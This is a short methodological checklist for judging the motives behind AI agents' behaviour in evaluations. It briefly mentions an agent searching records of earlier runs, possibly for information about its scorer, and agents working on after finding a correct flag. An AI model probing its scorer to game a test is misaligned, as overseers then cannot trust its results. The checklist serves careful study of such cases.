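1. **Describe the actions in neutral words first.** "The agent looked for records of earlier runs" leaves open whether it wanted answers or information about the scorer.
2. **List the rival explanations.** Include a habit from training, a misunderstanding and conflicting instructions, as well as other goals.
3. **Look for an action that only one explanation predicts.** The Hugging Face agents went on working after they had the correct flag.
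4. **Find out what the agent believed.** A false belief can make its behaviour look pointless or sinister.
5. **Give admissions more weight than silence.** Check whether training penalised the model for what it wrote.
6. **Ask how the investigators chose the quotations.** Find out how many cases they searched, who or what labelled them, and whether the developer could remove anything.
7. **Ask whether anyone has repeated the case with one thing changed.** If nobody has, treat the motive as a hypothesis, however well the story fits.
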